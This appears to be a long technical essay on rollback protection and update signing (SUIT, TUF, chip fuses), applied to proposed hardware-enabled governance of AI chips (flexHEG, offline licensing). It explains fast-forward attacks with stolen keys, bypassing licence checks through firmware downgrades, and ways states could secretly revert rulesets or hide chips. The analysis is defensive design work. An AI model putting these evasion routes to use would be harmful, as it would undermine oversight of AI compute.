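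The maker could sign instruction 42 in advance and lock it away. But if it leaked, anyone could use it to undo a good ruleset B until the maker issued instruction 43. A maker that goes out of business can't sign new instructions. Moran and colleagues' architecture lists updates for abandoned products among the problems that fall at least partly outside the IETF's work.

The device must still be able to receive and verify the instruction. According to Moran and colleagues, a boot loader that finds invalid firmware can recover only by choosing other valid firmware or obtaining new firmware. To obtain new firmware, a device may keep a recovery image that can only install an update. This would be useful for rulesets too. If ruleset B mistakenly forbade network connections, the device couldn't receive a correction unless the recovery image ignored the ruleset.

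A device that has been offline, like the computer in Apple's example, has an outdated number. If it last accepted instruction 40 and missed 41 and 42, an attacker can still use a saved copy of 41 to install B.

An expiry date on instruction 41 would limit this if the device has a trustworthy clock. If the attacker is on the network, the device can show the date to its user and ask for confirmation. If the user is the attacker, the information model suggests an online check, such as a trusted time server. A maker's final firmware should have no expiry date, so that owners can reinstall it later.

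*Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) provides a field for an expiry date. Devices need not support this field, but they must reject any instruction containing a command they do not support. A maker who adds an expiry date to an urgent correction could therefore stop some devices from installing it.

The device must also protect its stored number. The SUIT threat model excludes physical access to the device, but the person holding a console or an AI chip may be the one the rules restrict. If that person can reset the number to 39, the device will accept instructions 40 and 41 again. Ban's advice to keep the floor in a counter that no code can lower would apply here too, but fuses are poorly suited to storing this number. SUIT lets makers use the current time in seconds since 1970 as the sequence number, so that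 signers in different places don't have to agree on who uses which number. In December 2026 that time is about 1.8 billion seconds, which is far too many steps for a row of fuses.

### Old rules on repaired code

Like any re-release, instruction 42 can bring back a security hole, and its new number doesn't prevent this. Checking the content itself against a minimum version would have caught the mistake.

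The problem is smaller if the ruleset and the code that enforces it are separate files. The information model gives this division as an example and notes that the two parts may need approval from different parties. Suppose ruleset A originally came with code 1, which has a security hole, and the faulty ruleset B came with code 2, which closes it:

| How the maker packages them | What instruction 42 installs | Is the hole open? |
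|---|---|---|
| Rules and code in one image | ruleset A and code 1 | yes |
| Rules and code in separate files | ruleset A, leaving code 2 in place | no |

If the code and rules are in separate files, the maker can also use a floor for the code and numbered instructions for the rules. The floor permanently blocks code 1, while the maker can still return to earlier rules as often as necessary. Google did something similar for the Pixel 6 when it combined an older Android system with a repaired boot loader.

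Code 2 must still be able to read ruleset A, but the maker may never have tested the two together. Moran and Takayama define a condition that checks a component's version before an update proceeds. With this condition, instruction 42 could install A only on devices running code 2 or higher. A device still running code 1 would have to update its code first.

If separate teams number their instructions from one shared sequence, a device can refuse a valid correction. Suppose the rules team signs instruction 42 on Monday to restore ruleset A, and the code team signs 43 on Tuesday. A device that receives 43 first will refuse 42 and keep ruleset B. The rules team then has to sign its correction again as 44. Devices can avoid this problem by keeping a separate number for each part.

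Separation also can't remove a loophole in the rules. If B closed a loophole in A but set another limit too low, reissuing A would reopen it. The maker would have to write ruleset C, which keeps the loophole closed and corrects the limit. That takes longer than reissuing A, and C could contain new mistakes.

### The fast-forward attack

An attacker can also block legitimate updates by raising the version numbers far beyond their current values, so that computers treat later updates as rollbacks. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack, and MITRE warns of the same danger for the minimum version a device accepts.

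The attacker first needs control of a signing key. Locking the key inside special hardware does not always prevent this. The SUIT information model points out that an attacker who takes over a server connected to that hardware can have instructions signed without seeing the key.

Suppose a TUF timestamp file has number 57, and a thief uses a stolen key to publish one numbered 4 billion. Every computer that accepts it will reject the maker's next file, number 58. The maker could continue from 4 billion and one, unless the thief chose the highest number the format can hold. Replacing the stolen key doesn't solve this either, as long as the computers still store the thief's number.

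TUF therefore combines the replacement of keys with the removal of stored numbers:

1. The holders of the root keys sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key. Makers normally keep root keys offline, so the thief is unlikely to have them.
2. Each computer checks the new root file against the root keys it already trusts.
3. If the timestamp or snapshot key has changed, the computer deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, along with the numbers in them.
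4. It fetches new files signed with the new keys and accepts them under ordinary numbers, such as 58.

If the thief raised the version number of a targets file, the maker replaces the snapshot key, because the computer compares the version numbers of targets files with those in its stored snapshot.

Deleting the numbers erases the computer's record of which versions it has seen, but this doesn't allow a downgrade attack, because the old snapshots are signed with the old key, which the computer no longer accepts. The numbers only have to put files in order for as long as one key is valid. The root file has its own number, which the computer doesn't delete and which may rise only one step at a time. If a thief has enough root keys to sign a new root file, this recovery fails, and the maker has to deliver a new root file by some other route.

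The SUIT information model also recommends replacing signing keys from time to time, but it describes no way to reset the sequence number, so a maker would have to design one. Using clock time for sequence numbers could also cause the problem by accident. If a signing computer's clock were ten years fast, it would produce a number that signers with correct clocks wouldn't reach for ten years. They could recover by manually counting upwards from that number.

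Software faults can have a similar effect. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes one in tough, a program that fetches updates through TUF. When tough received a snapshot older than the one it had stored, it wrongly kept the timestamp file that came with it, and updates then failed until someone cleared the stored files.

### The same attack on fuses

If the number is stored in fuses, nobody can clear it. A thief with the maker's release key could sign a release with the highest number the counter can hold, and a device that installed and committed it would set every fuse. The maker might still be able to replace the key if the chip allows this, but the floor would stay at the maximum permanently.

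The device may still be usable, because the maker can sign a clean release with the maximum number. But the floor can no longer block a faulty release, as on any chip that has run out of fuses. The thief's release also passes the version check, so the maker can block it only by replacing the key, which is impossible on a chip with a permanent key.

A chip could limit the damage by using fuses to count key replacements instead of releases. It would keep the instruction number in protected, rewritable storage and, as TUF does, clear it whenever the maker replaced the key. Recovering from a key theft would then use only one fuse. The chip would still need to stop its holder from changing the number, and the maker would need a master key that the thief had not stolen.

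## Proposed rule updates on AI chips

Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), AI chips would check their own work against a ruleset, such as a limit on how much computation may go into training one AI model. States could change the ruleset once the chips were in use, and a faulty change could stop lawful work in every data centre that had installed it. In the update standards, whoever holds the signing key can return devices to old rules by issuing a new instruction. Under flexHEG, several rival states might have to sign that instruction together, and some of them would own chips that the rules restrict.

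### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. The first is an auxiliary processor, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction and block work that breaks the ruleset. The second is a secure enclosure around both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and may also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of fuses. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A faulty ruleset could therefore stop a chip from working but should not be able to destroy it.

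If owners used the guarantee processor only to prove facts about their work, such as that they trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, faulty updates would be a minor problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers voluntary updates sufficient for this use, because each proof shows which set of guarantees it rests on. An owner who hears of a fault can skip the update. But if the guarantee processor enforces the ruleset, an owner who dislikes a new rule could stay on the old ruleset, as miners did with Nvidia's permissive driver.

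Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but it is still a proposal. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the full system would be found mainly in new chips, while older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. An essay published by IFP, an American policy institute, calls for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. The programme would have to develop, among other things, a secure way to update the guarantee processor.

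### How a new ruleset would reach the chip

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor accepts an update if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it:

1. It computes the update's digest.
2. It skips signatures from parties that are not on its list, and any second signature from the same party.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that party's public key.
4. It accepts the update as soon as it has found *k* valid signatures.

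The required number could depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a value in a parameter file, within a set range, might need a smaller one.

An update could also change the list of parties or the value of *k*, and a mistake there would be worse than a mistake in a rule. If an update set *k* to 6 with only five parties on the list, no later update, including a correction, could collect enough signatures. The guarantee processor should therefore refuse any update that sets *k* higher than the number of listed parties, *n*.

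None of the four steps checks the update's age, so an old ruleset would pass. The guarantee processor therefore needs rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne list among its features.

In a companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose a stricter arrangement for states. A small group of major states or blocs must all sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a set period, for example three months, measured by a clock in the device. If the owner has not installed a newer ruleset by then, the device locks down or falls back on a restrictive baseline ruleset. The first rulesets might last only a month, so that bugs don't stay in use for long.

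With such lifetimes, all the chips would stop if the approvers failed to agree on the next ruleset in time. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current ruleset.

The technical report describes another way to force updates. The chip needs a licence that expires, and each licence sets a minimum version. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if it has run too long without a new licence, or if its version is below the minimum. Owners can load licences by any route, including a one-way data link, so the chips don't need an internet connection. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give operators more work.

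In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who devised the original concept, suggested much faster updates, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Corrections and faulty rules alike could then reach the chips within minutes of the approvers signing them. Microsoft's reversal of a faulty Windows fix in 2020 worked so well because few PCs had installed the fix by then. If every chip updates within ten minutes, a later reversal can't prevent any of them from installing the faulty rule.

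Dalrymple also wanted some updates to irreversibly restrict all later ones, so that states could credibly promise never to use the chips for certain purposes. An error in such a restriction would be as permanent as a blown fuse, and even a unanimous decision could not reverse it.

### Offline licensing on existing chips

A simpler system might run on existing AI chips after a firmware update. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version of offline licensing, in which a regulator allows each chip a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work:

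1. When the chip starts, or has used up its allowance, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence is for this chip, and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

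Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. Nvidia's H100 NVL, a card for AI work, runs at 1,080 to 1,785 million cycles a second (Nvidia, 2024). At those speeds, the licence would last about 6.5 to 11 days.

The check is part of the firmware, so an owner could bypass the whole system by reinstalling older signed firmware that lacks the check. Petrie relies on rollback protection to prevent this. Owners would raise the chip's minimum firmware version when they installed the new firmware, and the regulator would ask for an attestation that includes that minimum.

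The record of used licences needs protection too, because an owner who could erase it could use one licence many times. Petrie suggests storing the record in spare fuses but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse and lasted six and a half days, a chip in constant use would run out of 100 fuses in less than two years. The regulator could issue larger licences, but would then have to wait longer before it could stop a chip by refusing the next one. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence made for that number, much as an iPhone does when it installs an update.

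Nvidia documents rollback protection for the H100 NVL. A separate security chip on the card, the CEC, checks the main chip's firmware before it may start and provides attestation. Nvidia told customers in a notice that products without a working CEC keep the rollback protection but cannot attest to their firmware. For those products, a regulator would need another way to confirm that the owner had raised the minimum firmware version.

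Some firmware updates for these chips are already one-way. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that servers with Hopper-generation chips, such as the H100, have no supported way to return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier when they use Secure AI features, which protect data during processing. It is unclear from the wording whether the chips refuse the old firmware or Nvidia just doesn't provide support for the downgrade. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2* lists version 1.8.1 of the AI chips' firmware package, probably from the same series, in a release for DGX H100 and H200 servers. Nvidia gives administrators an official way to force a downgrade on this family of servers, so anti-rollback protection evidently does not block every return to older firmware.

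*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that chips of these two generations run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A regulator that discovered a mistake in the licensing firmware would therefore need Nvidia's cooperation to correct it.

### A state that goes back and a state that waits

Aarne and Petrie generally assume that flexHEG chips would refuse old rulesets, but they see a danger whether or not chips do. Suppose several states agree on a new rule. If chips accept old rulesets, a state can install the new one, show the others an attestation, and then secretly go back to the old one. If chips refuse them, a state can delay its own installation until the others have finished, and it will then be the only one that can still break the new rule.

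A ruleset's expiry date limits how long a state can delay installing the next one. If the old ruleset expires on 31 March and the other states install the new one by 10 January, a state that delays has 80 days in which only it can work under the old rules.

Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement between two powers gives an idea of how tempting this would be. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, winning an AI race has a value of *W*, and losing it or causing a catastrophe has a value of 0. If *p* is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the probability that the first power to break the agreement would win the race, then cooperation is the better choice as long as

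*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, the values Aarne and Petrie use as an example, *q* must stay below 0.74. Their model covers secret violations in general rather than late updates, but an 80-day head start would raise *q*, especially if the other power had already updated its own chips and could not reverse the update. If the other power could return to the old rules once it discovered the delay, the late state would gain less by waiting. Allowing authorised reversions could therefore make an agreement more stable, as well as allow faulty rules to be repaired.

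The approvers could also remove most of the advantage of waiting to install new rules by giving each ruleset a start date. States would install the new rules early, but the chips would keep applying the old rules until the day those expired everywhere. This would require a trustworthy clock, which is already needed to enforce the rulesets' lifetimes.

A state could attest that a chip runs the new rules and then return to the old ones, because an attestation shows the chip at only one moment. Petrie and colleagues describe a method that could help, in which a data centre produces signed records of all its work and shows that they add up to its full capacity. If each record included the ruleset in force, a secret return would show up either as work under the old rules or as missing capacity.

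Such records don't help with chips that a state hides. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could claim to have lost some chips in transit and move them to a secret data centre. The old ruleset on those chips would eventually expire, but if one signature were enough to extend it, an approver could publicly sign a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own use. The chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

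To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, or keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second idea to further research. Any quick way to restore old rules would need similar safeguards, because an approver could abuse it in the same way.

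### Rules that can only loosen

Owners may fear that the approvers will impose increasingly strict rules on chips already sold. A ratchet would prevent this by allowing the rules only to become more permissive. According to Aarne and Petrie, the approvers could achieve the same effect in practice by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom.

Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet unsuitable in many cases, because governments may want to start with loose rules and tighten them when new evidence of danger appears. They can imagine one being used after a serious AI incident, when states might forbid all computation above a moderate size on the new chips and add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe.

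A ratchet works well if an update is too strict, because owners can refuse it and a later update may loosen the rule again. But correcting an update that is too permissive would mean tightening the rules, which owners could refuse, so an accidental exception would stay in force on every chip whose owner wanted to keep it. Aarne and Petrie also point out that owners could not be made to install security fixes for the original firmware.

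The baseline ruleset has a similar weakness. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it would guarantee some forms of computation even if the approvers refused to sign anything else. It might allow any work on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, as well as specific tasks the authorities had declared safe, such as running a certain AI model with its safeguards in place. Aarne and Petrie also consider a fallback that slows the chip but nobody can revoke.

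The guarantee means little if the approvers can replace the baseline ruleset whenever they like, so they must not be able to. But this also prevents them from reliably correcting its mistakes. Owners who benefit from a loophole in the baseline would refuse the correction, and anyone could use the loophole by letting the current ruleset expire, which takes at most three months. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG, and the damage a single mistake could do is a good reason to wait.

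### A ruleset that counts operations twice

Counting the operations that went into an AI model is hard because thousands of chips exchange their results. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. They show that a single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. Chip A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

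An update could introduce such an error by accident. In the following invented example, the faulty update counts every operation twice, to keep the numbers simple. The conclusions are an analysis of the flexHEG design, not claims by its authors.

Ruleset 8 allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations. Ruleset 9 keeps this limit and also requires regular safety tests during large runs, but it contains the counting error. A laboratory installs ruleset 9 and begins a lawful run on chips that together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. After 29 days the chips have performed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the guarantee processors have counted 10²⁶ and halt the run. The laboratory wants to return to ruleset 8 because it counts correctly, while another owner, the attacker, wants to return to it to avoid the safety tests.

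No start-up test would have found the error, since the chips worked normally for four weeks. A start date could have helped, because the guarantee processors could have run the new counter beside the old one while ruleset 8 was still in force. The laboratory would have noticed on the first day that one total was twice the other.

The run's own records also contain the wrong total, so even under ruleset 8 the saved run would appear to have used its whole allowance. The laboratory could try to load it as outside data, but Petrie and Aarne's method restricts such data so that nobody can disguise one large run as several small ones. An auditor must vouch for the data, or the chips accept it only after a delay, perhaps of months. Going back to ruleset 8 would let the laboratory start new runs at once, but to continue the halted one it would also need an auditor to confirm the true count.

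A ratchet that compared only the limits would not have stopped ruleset 9. The new ruleset in effect halves the allowance, but its limit is still 10²⁶, so the comparison would not show that it is stricter.

Extending the lifetime of the current ruleset, ruleset 9, would not help the laboratory either. The extension prevents a lock-down when the approvers disagree, but it would also keep the faulty ruleset in force. If the approvers let ruleset 9 expire instead, the chips would lock down or fall back on the baseline ruleset, which would not permit a run of this size. Extending ruleset 8 would help only owners who had not yet installed ruleset 9, which would reward them for delaying the update.

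The approvers can sign a corrected ruleset 10, but if all must agree, any one of them can block the repair. An approver whose laboratories are not near the limit loses nothing by waiting, and might demand a concession for its signature. If *k* of *n* signatures are enough, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block the repair. With five approvers and *k* = 4, two would have to refuse. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed for a veto at *n* − *k*, but that would leave exactly *k* votes in favour, enough to pass the update.) A lower threshold makes it easier to repair a faulty rule, but also to impose a new rule on a state that objects.

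If a smaller majority can change parameters, it could raise the limit to 2 × 10²⁶ as a stopgap, provided this value is within the permitted range. The laboratory could then perform the 10²⁶ real operations that the approvers meant to allow. But this works only because the error in this example doubles every count. With a single running total, the error would depend on how often the chips exchanged results. A run with few exchanges would have a nearly correct count, so the higher limit would allow almost 2 × 10²⁶ real operations.

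How soon the laboratory can run ruleset 8 again depends on where the chips store their minimum version and when that minimum rises. The table assumes that the chips still have a copy of ruleset 8 or can obtain one.

| Design | The laboratory | The owner avoiding the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fuse that the chip sets when it installs ruleset 9 | cannot run ruleset 8 and must wait for ruleset 10 | cannot run ruleset 8 |
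| A floor that rises after a successful start | must also wait, because the floor rose four weeks ago | could go back only before the first successful start |
| A separate floor, which the approvers have left at 8 | can return to ruleset 8 at once | can also return, until a signed release raises the floor |
| A re-release of ruleset 8 as ruleset 10 | gets the old rules back once the approvers have signed | gets the same rules at the same time |
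| A floor set by the licence | can return with a licence that allows version 8 | cannot return without such a licence |

The fuse protects best against the second owner, but the laboratory loses a week of large training runs for every week the approvers need for ruleset 10. A trial long enough to catch the fault would take one month of a three-month lifetime, and during that month any owner could avoid the safety tests.

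With a separate floor, like the one in Caliptra, ruleset 8 must also not have expired. If it expired during the four weeks before the fault appeared, the laboratory could install it, but the chips would lock down. The approvers could then extend ruleset 8 instead of ruleset 9. If an extension needs only a majority, no single approver could block the laboratory's return to the old rules. The extension would also let every other owner skip the safety tests until it ended.

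Re-releasing the earlier ruleset treats all owners alike, and nobody can do it secretly. But it removes the safety tests everywhere, including at laboratories that never came near the limit, so an approver who had insisted on the tests would have good reason to refuse. A new ruleset could instead keep the tests and correct the counter, but it would take longer to write and check.

The licence is the most precise of the five. The laboratory's current licence sets the minimum at 9, and the next one could lower it to 8, whereas nobody can lower a minimum set by a fuse. If licences name a single chip, as Petrie's do, the second owner can't use the laboratory's licence. The remaining 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take 29 days, so a 30-day licence would be enough once an auditor had confirmed the count. The issuer could require the laboratory to carry out the safety tests under supervision in the meantime.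 When the licence ran out, the next one could set the minimum at 10.

This would work only if the ruleset were a separate file with no minimum version stored in fuses. If a rule change were a firmware update, as Aarne and Petrie treat it, the guarantee processor's own rollback protection would block ruleset 8 even if the licence permitted it. The chip would also have to accept licences only in rising order, as in Petrie's design. Otherwise, an owner could save a licence with a low minimum and use it again later.

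Anyone who can lower the minimum can also loosen the rules. A government that could issue such licences alone could quietly exempt its own laboratories. If all the approvers had to sign, each could again veto the repair. Requiring a majority might be a reasonable compromise for a short return to the previous ruleset, because every approver has already accepted those rules once. The other states would still need to know about each exemption. Petrie and colleagues would like authorities to be able to prove which licences they have issued, but note that proving no others exist is harder.
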